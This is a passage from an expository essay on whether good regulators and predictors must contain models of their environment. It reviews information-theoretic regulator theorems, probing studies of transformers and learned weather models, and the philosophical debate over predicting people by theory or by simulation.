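Many regulators only have to make the outcome less variable. In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how far a regulator can do this with a given amount of information. Let X be the state of a system before the regulator acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any regulator could achieve without sensing the state, from any starting distribution. Then

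H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A),

where I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state and the action. A regulator that beats every unsensing regulator by half a bit must therefore take actions that carry at least half a bit of information about the state.

For example, suppose the state is a fair bit, and the regulator can either flip it or leave it alone. Without sensing, no way of flipping can lower the entropy of a bit, so B = 0. Now suppose a sensor misreads the bit 11% of the time, and the regulator flips the bit whenever the sensor shows 1. The bit ends up as 0 in 89% of cases, so its entropy falls from one bit to about half a bit. This reduction equals the information the action carries about the original state, so the regulator reaches the limit exactly.

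The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider only the cases in which the regulator takes one particular action. In those cases it does the same as a regulator that always takes that action without sensing anything, so it reduces the entropy by at most B.
2. Averaging over all actions gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B, where the bar means "once the action is known".
3. Knowing the action lowers the uncertainty about X by exactly I(X; A), and it can't raise the average uncertainty about Y. Substituting H(X) − I(X; A) for H(X|A), and H(Y) for H(Y|A), gives the limit.

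Some systems need no sensing because B is already large. Thick walls, for example, reduce swings in a house's temperature without measuring anything. Sensing also doesn't guarantee success, since a regulator can collect information without using it well.

In the good regulator theorem, a "model" is only a statistical dependence between the system's state and the regulator's action. A wire from a sensor to a switch would provide it, and the theorem implies nothing about whether the regulator could predict the system's next state.

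The limit also depends on measuring success by entropy. Suppose a machine carries out a million-bit instruction only if it comes with the right 50-bit password. Someone who knows the password can choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ results, while someone who doesn't has almost no influence on the machine. If success is instead measured by the range of results a controller can bring about, 50 bits of information can provide far more than 50 bits of control.

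### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including thermostats. In their setup, a regulator and its environment change deterministically in discrete steps, and an observer decides which joint states are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is at least one set of acceptable joint states that the two never leave once they are in it.

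Take a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 °C and 21 °C. The room warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The system then cycles through four joint states:

| Heater | Temperatures at which it has this setting |
|---|---|
| **On** | 19 °C or 20 °C |
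| **Off** | 20 °C or 21 °C |

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 °C or 21 °C. These beliefs are consistent with the evidence. When the heater is on, someone who believes the room is at 19 °C or 20 °C would expect 20 °C or 21 °C a minute later. If the thermometer then shows 21 °C, the thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 °C or 21 °C", includes the true temperature. If it shows 20 °C, the heater stays on and the belief is still "19 °C or 20 °C". The thermostat has lost some detail, which the definition allows as long as the belief does not exclude a state that is still possible.

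The same method works for any good regulator. For each internal state, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it within the chosen set. The theorem shows that the regulator and its environment never leave the set exactly when these lists update consistently as beliefs. Every state on the lists is acceptable, so the regulator "believes" that its goal is being met. The proof is short because the lists contain the same information as the set.

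The theorem is so general partly because it allows trivial beliefs. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must start with building a model.

The beliefs attributed to a regulator also depend partly on the observer, who chooses where the regulator ends and the environment begins, what the regulator's goal is, and which set of joint states to use. Another observer could make different choices and attribute different beliefs to the same regulator. But the choices aren't arbitrary, because the regulator's behaviour determines which interpretations are consistent.

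The twelve-position dial shows when the beliefs have to be detailed. Suppose a device must show which half the dial is in at every tick. If a sensor reports the half each time, the device needs only two internal states, each corresponding to a belief that the dial is in one of six positions. If the device has to work without seeing the dial, it must distinguish all twelve positions, as the predictor of halves must, so it needs at least twelve states, each corresponding to a belief in a single position.

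Both devices produce the same outputs, but the one without a sensor has to carry an exact copy of the dial's movement because it has no other source of that information.

### When a regulator makes the output simpler

Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two programs, W and R, that exchange signals and produce a string of output. He measures success by the fall in Kolmogorov complexity when someone switches the regulator on:

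Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on).

In his theorem, the regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information, so that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. The number of bits saved is

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R).

Suppose someone sees the output but not the programs, and gives each possible pair of programs a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of its joint description. Ruffini proves that, after seeing the output, the probability of any single pair is at most

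C × 2^(M − Δ)

for some constant C. W must be complicated enough to produce the unregulated output, so a pair that shares no information needs a description at least Δ bits longer, up to a constant, than the regulated output does. Every bit the two programs share shortens their joint description by one bit, which doubles the limit.

He then states that the total probability of all pairs with M ≤ Δ − k is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. That would mean a regulator with a large Δ almost certainly shares nearly Δ bits with the world. But the limit on the total doesn't follow from the limit on each pair, because there may be a huge number of them.

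Some worlds print a fixed string of n random bits unless the regulator sends them a 1, in which case they print only zeros. A regulator that always sends 1 is a very short program and shares almost no information with any of these worlds, yet Δ is about n. Each pair of world and regulator has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ up to a constant factor, as the theorem requires. But there are about 2ⁿ such worlds, one for almost every n-bit string, so their total probability stays roughly constant as n grows. Under the stated limit, it would shrink like 2⁻ⁿ.

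Similarly, a mute button greatly reduces complexity by turning a radio's hiss into silence, but it contains no information about the hiss.

Ruffini warns that a simple output in a single episode doesn't show that the regulator and the world share information. For example, if a world multiplies its result by whatever the regulator sends, sending 0 makes the output all zeros. His appendix also contains a world much like the ones above, which prints random bits unless the regulator first sends a run of zeros. He therefore recommends looking for a large Δ that persists across many tasks. This helps only if the tasks require different responses, since a regulator that always sends 0 would pass every repeat of the multiplication task.

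### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

The theorem closest to the LessWrong commenter's claim concerns agents that can achieve many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and the agent has at least two possible actions. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may be to reach a certain state next or to reach it eventually. Goals can also form sequences, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

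The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or how it works inside.

The procedure for extracting the probabilities uses either-or goals. For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with some probability p, and that the agent can always close the hatch and try again. An investigator gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed:

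- press a red button, pull the lever 20 times, and have the hatch open at most k times;
- press a green button, pull the lever 20 times, and have the hatch open more than k times.

The agent has to press a button before it pulls the lever, so its choice reveals which result is more likely. If p is 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
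| **12** | 0.23 | 0.77 | Green |
| **13** | 0.39 | 0.61 | Green |
| **14** | 0.58 | 0.42 | Red |
| **15** | 0.76 | 0.24 | Red |

An agent that makes the best choices switches from green to red at k = 14, so the investigator estimates p as 14/20, or 0.7. Similar questions about every state and action give a complete set of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

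The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If δ is 0.2, it must achieve at least 80% of the best possible chance of success. Pressing the wrong button gives only 64% of the best chance at k = 13 and 71% at k = 14, so the agent still has to switch at the same point. If δ is 0.3, it may also press green at k = 14, and the estimate could then be 0.75.

In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

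√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048 at a depth of 201 and 0.024 at a depth of 801, so halving this limit takes about four times the depth. Even a rather unsuccessful agent must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the error is again at most about 0.048 at a depth of 1,801.

The agent can know much less about rare events. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, the limit on the error at a depth of 201 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, or three times the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure and report that it recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the theorem's competence assumption.

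Agents that look only one step ahead need not carry a model. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent must achieve its goal immediately after its first action, even perfect choices place no useful limits on what the transition probabilities could be. Suppose the lever opens the hatch with probability 0.7 and a pedal opens it with probability 0.2. An agent that wants the hatch open at the next step pulls the lever, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98, so its choice shows only that the lever is more likely to work.

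An agent that can experiment before it commits may also need to know less in advance. If it could pull the lever a few hundred times before choosing a button, it could estimate p from the results. The theorem is also limited to agents that observe the full state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of it.

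The theorem makes the commenter's claim exact, with greater depth and a lower failure rate requiring a more accurate model. But this model is information contained in the agent's policy, which specifies the choices it would make for every goal and history. An agent that looked up those choices in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without calculating probabilities or stepping through states.

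Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle whether he was right. It shows that a general agent must learn how its environment behaves, but the proof doesn't require the agent to represent that knowledge explicitly.

### What the theorems require inside the regulator

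| Theorem | Main conditions | Meaning of "model" | Does it constrain internal computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wentworth** | Best decisions, smallest memory, varied later problems | A memory that matches the posterior one for one | Partly: what the memory holds, but not how the regulator computes it |
| **Francis and Wonham** | A linear system and robust, complete removal of the error | A copy of the disturbance's dynamics | Yes: the rule that part of the controller's state follows |
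| **Baltieri and colleagues** | The system settles, and the controller then runs by itself | A homomorphic image of the settled system | Yes, but mostly by assumption |
| **Touchette and Lloyd** | A larger fall in entropy than is possible without sensing | Information that the action carries about the state | No |
| **Virgo and colleagues** | The system stays within a set of acceptable states | Consistent beliefs that an observer can attribute | No: it only interprets the states |
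| **Ruffini** | A much simpler output with the regulator on | Information shared by two programs | No |
| **Richens and colleagues** | Good performance on many goals with several steps | Transition probabilities that the agent's choices reveal | No: only the information in the policy |

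## What have trained neural networks been found to carry when they predict well?

Theorems about ideal predictors don't establish what a trained neural network contains, but researchers can investigate this by recording the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer. If they know what process produced the data, they can compare the activations with that process.

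### Reading a posterior out of a network

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a process that visits three hidden states, A, B and C, in turn. It emits 0 on leaving A, 1 on leaving B, and 0 or 1 with equal probability on leaving C.

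A predictor that joins in the middle doesn't know the hidden state, but it can keep a posterior. Let η be its current probabilities for the three states, written as a row. Let Tₓ be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state while printing the symbol x. After seeing x, the new posterior is

η′ = ηTₓ / s,

where s is the sum of the entries of ηTₓ. If the predictor starts by giving each state a probability of one third, its posterior changes as follows:

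| Symbols seen | A | B | C | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **1** | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **1, 0** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **0, 1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the one after it. That second symbol is certain to be 0 after "0, 1" but has a 25% chance of being 0 after "1, 0".

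Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a harder process, Mess3, which also has three hidden states. Its possible posteriors form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, which estimates the posterior from weighted sums of the activations:

b ≈ Wa + c.

Here a is a list of 64 activations from the network's last layer, b is the posterior, and the researchers fitted the weights W and constants c by linear regression. The estimates reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs that they held back from the fitting. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting.

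Another process prints two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The trained network still represented these posteriors differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true posteriors, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but the match with distances between next-bit forecasts was much weaker, at 0.31. The probe needed activations from all layers because the last layer alone had lost some of the distinctions.

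These were small networks trained on a single process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models without further training. They prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov processes. Linear probes recovered the posterior with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

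Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail, typically forecast about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. For most combinations of model and process, the researchers could extract better forecasts from the activations than the model gave.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can compute the posterior from the activations, but not that the network itself does so. For example, suppose a network has one activation for each possible symbol, which is 1 if that symbol came last and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could then recover any quantity that depends only on the last symbol, even if the rest of the network ignored these activations.

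Balcells and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their controls. They prompted the models with sequences in which each symbol was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. For three of their four families of processes, probes on the activations from these sequences recovered the full process's posteriors surprisingly well. The probes did better on the real sequences for most processes, but part of a high R² evidently comes from short-range patterns.

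*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a similar control in more realistic conditions. A hidden variable with eight states steered a teacher language model, and a student model learned from the resulting text. A probe recovered the posterior over the hidden states from the student. But it also did fairly well on a control network that had seen the eight states equally often without learning which state tends to follow which. Learning those transitions raised the probe's R² by only about 0.08.

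Researchers can test whether a network uses a posterior by replacing it and observing the output. Balcells and colleagues replaced it at the last ten symbols of the prompt with the posterior that a different history would have produced. When they did this in layers in the last third of the network, the forecast moved to the one implied by the inserted posterior and was about as accurate as an unmodified forecast. Inserting a random posterior did not have this effect.

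A posterior determines the next-symbol forecast, so inserting a posterior also inserts its forecast, and it remains unclear which of them produces the effect. Balcells and colleagues were able to change the posterior without changing that forecast and trace the effect through later layers, but they could not establish whether the extra information affects later predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar replacement experiment on a transformer that predicts two interacting agents. The transformer's forecasts were almost as accurate after the replacement as before. Blending the old and new posteriors in different proportions suggested that the network had learned how forecasts depend on beliefs instead of memorising cases.

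This is good evidence that some networks contain structure that mirrors their source, at least for small processes chosen partly because the models predict them well. But that structure, like causal states, reflects the source's probabilities rather than its mechanism.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a harder test because the rule behind them applies to far more than future positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

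Vafa and colleagues then tested what the network had learned by adapting it to new tasks. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although unlike a linear probe it doesn't read activations. It works as follows:

1. Choose a possible world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network briefly on each dataset.
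4. Compare the copies' answers on other inputs. If the network tends to generalise by state, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently.

For example, suppose a walker starts at the left end of a row of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" and "right" both end on the second square. If the researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random and train the network on a few walks, each labelled by its final square, a network that generalises by square should give these two walks the same label.

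The orbit network did poorly on a version of this test with 100 datasets, in which the answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on 1% of the true gravitational force vectors for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law.

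The board game Othello gave a similar result. The transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating equivalent move sequences alike, almost the same as an untrained network (0.71). It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, worse than the untrained network's 0.84. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

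Two boards with the same legal moves may allow different moves later, so a predictor that carries forward only its merged state can't merge them. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry a complete board from one move to the next.

### Replies to the orbit study

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's representations of these tokens with an R² of only 0.86, and a network needs accurate positions to compute accurate distances and forces.

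Liu and colleagues trained smaller transformers on plain coordinates from simulated elliptical orbits. They added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to tolerate their own earlier errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see:

| Past positions visible | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
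| **100** | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network's activations closely matched Newton's forces. With 100, they matched the ellipse that Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits before Newton. Fitting an ellipse and continuing along it is a shortcut, like using a closed formula, because the predictor doesn't need to work out the force at each step. Networks that saw more positions also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise having less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points.

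Their result shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's law from orbits, but it does not refute the original finding. They used linear probes, which have the weakness described above, and did not repeat the adaptation test. They also had to withhold most of the record from the network to make it more Newtonian.

Some orbits don't contain enough information to identify the force law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a circle of radius 1. An attraction that grows in proportion to distance and one that falls with its square can produce exactly the same motion, although at twice the distance the first is eight times as strong as the second. This ambiguity can't explain the whole failure, because Vafa and colleagues trained on many systems with orbits of different shapes.

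A planet's mass is a more serious problem, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, while the force on it is proportional to its mass. In principle, the sun's slight wobble reveals the mass. But Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and each bin was nearly three times that width. The positions therefore gave the network little information about the strength of the force in a new system, which may explain part of the failure to recover the formula. This lack of information doesn't explain errors in how the force changes along a single orbit, since the mass stays the same.

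A network can contain an accurate map and still fail tests of its behaviour, which is another reason to be careful with negative results. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through New York and concluded that the networks had not recovered the street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports from a reanalysis that the network trained on random walks does contain a highly faithful map of Manhattan. It also reports that interventions on the network's activations show it using the map to navigate, and that its mistakes had other causes.

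But some gaps in what networks learn don't close with scale. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict the next state in an artificial world where some moves reverse others. They were right on 100% of the moves they had seen in training, but on under 1% of the reverse moves that the researchers had held back. Larger networks and longer training did not help. A network of the same size, trained in a different way on sequences of moves, was right on 97% of the held-back moves.

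### Skipping steps with a few layers

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a rule. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run a long process like this one step per layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that transformers can compute an automaton's states with far fewer layers than there are symbols, and reports that ordinary training finds such solutions.

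One general method is to combine the moves in pairs, as with the random number generators described earlier. Each symbol acts on the states in a fixed way, so a first round can combine the actions of neighbouring symbols, a second can combine those results, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,000 symbols. For some automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. If each 1 moves a twelve-position dial forward five positions and each 0 leaves it alone, a network can find the final position without computing the intermediate ones, by counting the 1s in a single layer, multiplying by five and taking the remainder after division by 12.

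Such solutions often fail on inputs longer than those in training. A network that has only seen inputs of up to 100 symbols can learn the right remainder for each count from 0 to 100 without learning how to divide, so it will have no learned remainder for a count of 150. By contrast, a recurrent network updates a stored state after every symbol and can repeat the same update however long the input is. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) attributes transformers' brittleness on longer inputs to shortcuts of this kind.

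*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn to track states fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need much more data to handle several lengths, even when all those lengths appear in training. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that reusing the same layers helps networks handle longer inputs, while enlarging an ordinary transformer helps much less. But even networks that reuse layers fall to nearly chance accuracy on much longer inputs.

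Whether a network learns a shortcut can depend on when the shortcut becomes available. Suppose each number in a sequence is the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. From the fifth number on, each is also twice the previous number minus the one four places back. For example, 24 = 2 × 13 − 2. This shortcut uses two numbers instead of three but needs one from further back, so it starts to work one place later than the original rule. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) tested transformers on sequences like this, with arithmetic on remainders. When the shortcut became available nine or more places after the original rule, the networks tended to learn the original rule directly.

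### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Pseudorandom generators leave less room for approximate patterns, since each output should look unrelated to the last. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which follow the rule

x → ax + c (mod m).

The networks had to continue sequences whose multiplier a and constant c did not appear in their training data. They succeeded for a fixed modulus m as large as 2³², or about four billion. In a harder version, where the modulus was also new, they succeeded with moduli up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

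Tao and colleagues looked inside the networks and found that they had factored the modulus and split the numbers into digits. The toy generator x → 5x + 3 (mod 16) shows why digits help. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on. In four-digit binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two every four, and the last three every eight. After seeing eight outputs, a predictor can get the next one by taking the output from eight steps earlier, keeping its last three digits and flipping the first, without working out the multiplier or the constant.

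The networks therefore used a real regularity of the generator, but they did not necessarily run its rule. Li and Zeng (2025) prove in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* that a transformer can run the rules of linear congruential generators and the widely used Mersenne Twister step by step if it writes out its intermediate results.

Linear congruential generators fail the next-bit test, so these results don't threaten the generators that cryptographers use. Finzi and colleagues' transformers made no progress on Rule 30, which shows how quickly learning can stop when a network finds no regularity of this kind.

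### Weather forecasts that miss the butterfly effect

Learned weather models have to predict without access to the exact state of the atmosphere. They train on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and predict the atmosphere's next state, typically 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, they take their own predictions as input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have outperformed the best physics-based forecasts on standard scores up to ten days ahead, and that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

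Researchers test how a learned weather model handles small errors by running it many times from slightly different starting states and measuring how quickly the winds diverge. In physics-based models, very small differences grow fastest, because they begin in small, quick motions such as those in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales. Each further halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by less. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that this behavior, the butterfly effect in its strict sense, was missing from Pangu-Weather, a leading learned model, and they later found the same in models with other designs.

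Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the gap to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced rapid error growth similar to the true system's, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large.

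The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time comes closer to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only two days.

The one-hour version feeds its output back in 24 times as often, so its mistakes have more chances to build up, which may also explain some of the lost accuracy. But in the simplified atmosphere, networks given only the slow variables mostly still failed to reproduce the butterfly effect even at the shortest time step, so frequent steps alone don't produce it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour version has the true butterfly effect, and they note that it produces small-scale variation that the real data barely contain.

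Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from the present. These worked for 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forecasts worked for 9.1 days ahead. A physics-based model run backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere and, in reverse, magnify every error. The learned dynamics are therefore smoother and more reversible than the real ones. The researchers suggest that this improves the forecasts, because the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without the fast-growing errors that small motions produce.

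Newer weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with a leading physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each, all starting on the same day in June 2021. In all four models, errors spread from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. The three purely learned models also had realistic amounts of energy at most scales, but they did not move energy between scales the way the atmosphere does.

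The fourth, NeuralGCM, combines learned parts with physical equations and did reproduce this transfer. But at scales of around 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected spread and did not diverge rapidly. The purely learned models already had about as much spread as possible at that scale, so the comparison did not test whether they could produce rapid growth in spread. The results also come from only one starting date and one height in the atmosphere.

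### Why average error blurs a forecast

A more visible fault of early learned weather models was that their forecasts were too smooth. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns has a total squared error of 200. A forecast of 20 mm for one and none for the other has an error of zero if it is right and 800 if it is wrong, or 400 on average. Training on squared error therefore favours the forecast of 10 mm for both towns, even though that outcome cannot happen. These models placed weather systems accurately but underestimated extreme wind and rain.

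The newer models largely avoid this, either by drawing random samples of possible weather or by training on a different score. For one quantity, such as the rain in one town, the continuous ranked probability score is

(average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ (average distance between forecasts),

and lower is better. If half the forecasts give the town 20 mm and half give it none, the score is 10 − 5 = 5, whichever happens. If they all give it 10 mm, the score is 10. The model is thus better off producing distinct, realistic possibilities than one average. Chen and colleagues describe this method as effective against blurring in AIFS-ENS, the learned model of the European weather centre, although AIFS-ENS and Google DeepMind's GenCast build up too much energy at the smallest scales.

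GenCast produces sharp forecasts but still lacks the butterfly effect, while some of the networks trained on squared error in the simplified atmosphere had it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that blurring is not the main reason the effect goes missing.

### Accuracy as evidence

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model is faithful, and a more faithful model can be less accurate. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than those that came closer to computing forces, and weather networks became less accurate as their errors began to grow more realistically. In both cases, following the target's dynamics more closely made the predictor more sensitive to small errors.

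Accuracy shows that a network makes the distinctions its score depends on. Accuracy is better evidence of a faithful model when the test requires distinctions that training did not reward, such as those needed for forces, reverse moves or much longer inputs. Failure on such a test is less conclusive, because a predictor, like the Manhattan network, may contain a faithful model and still make mistakes when using it.

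## Can people be predicted without simulating them?

People often predict one another's behaviour without going through anything like the process that produces it. One participant in the LessWrong thread gave the example of toddlers crying at *Bambi*. Anyone who has seen this can predict, without feeling sad, that the toddlers will cry at other stories in which a parent dies. But the same participant argued that nobody can reliably predict genuinely new intelligent actions without being intelligent, since anyone who could predict the solutions to new mathematical problems could do mathematics.

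The two examples correspond loosely to two accounts of how people ordinarily predict each other, which philosophers and psychologists have debated since the 1980s.

### Theory and simulation

On the theory view, people rely on generalisations about how minds work, usually without being aware of them. One such generalisation is that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. If Steve wants a banana and believes only the grocery store has any left, he will probably go there.

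On the simulation view, people predict others by using their own minds as models. To predict a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what she would do, and expects the opponent to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces the modern version to papers that Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published in 1986, and names Alvin Goldman as an influential early defender.

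In this debate, "simulation" means reusing one's own mental processes to predict someone else, which is different from step-by-step simulation. Someone with a complete theory of decision-making could work through every stage of Steve's decision on paper. That would be a step-by-step simulation, but philosophers would count it as using a theory, because she would be applying knowledge about decisions rather than making a decision herself.

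Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is just a way of applying a theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is built much like other people and unlike a bridge. Similarly, someone with two identical clocks can run one ahead to find out when the other will chime. She needs the first clock to be a faithful model of the second, but she doesn't need to know how clocks work.

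### When people predict wrongly

If people predict others by running their own decision-making machinery, they should get even the oddities of human behaviour right. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that they often don't. One of their examples was an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their ticket and others were handed one. When Langer's team later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had picked their own wanted nearly nine dollars on average, and the others about two. People who only hear about the experiment generally fail to predict this difference, although many of them would presumably have shown it themselves. We would expect this kind of error if people predict behaviour from a theory that is mistaken.

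Simulationists replied that the inputs were wrong. Reading a description of the experiment differs a lot from holding a ticket one has chosen, so a sound simulation could still give the wrong answer, just as a perfect weather model fails when it starts from bad measurements. The reply is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse any failed prediction. To test it, researchers would have to give people more realistic inputs and check whether their predictions improve.

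Other mistakes support the simulation view. People tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, as we would expect if they used their own minds as models and failed to set aside their own knowledge.

Many researchers now combine the two views. One reason is a study of Huntington's disease, which can damage the ability to feel disgust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with this damage also have trouble recognising disgust in faces, even though they can see normally and know what disgust is. But they can still recognise from other visual evidence that someone is disgusted. They seem to have lost a way of recognising disgust that depends on feeling it, but kept one that depends on knowledge. An unfeeling observer could use the second way to predict the toddlers' tears.

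### Heal's argument

Heal's own account is also a hybrid, but she thinks that no experiment could remove simulation from it altogether. Suppose a colleague has a meeting in another city at nine and learns that the trains are on strike. To predict what the colleague will conclude, we need to know about trains, roads and hotels. A theory of her mind that covered such cases would have to include everything she might think about and how it fits together. We can already think about these subjects ourselves, so we predict her conclusion by working out what follows from her beliefs.

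The argument applies only to thoughts connected by reasons. If a friend wants sushi and believes that a certain restaurant delivers it, we can reason as he would and predict that he will call the restaurant. If he has taken an unfamiliar drug, reasoning as he would doesn't help us predict its effects, and we need to know what the drug does.

Even when people reason their way to a decision, a predictor can sometimes predict it without repeating their reasoning. A neighbour may have worked out the best route to her office years ago, but anyone who has watched her drive off can predict tomorrow's route from her habit. Someone who has lived through several lockdowns might predict whether a government will impose another this week without analysing the data behind the decision.

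Predicting people without simulating them is easier when there are few possible answers. Suppose a mathematician has to say whether a random 100-digit number is prime. Only about one in 230 such numbers is, so a predictor who knows only this can predict "not prime" every time and be right more than 99% of the time. But if someone selects the numbers so that half are prime, this predictor is right only half the time.

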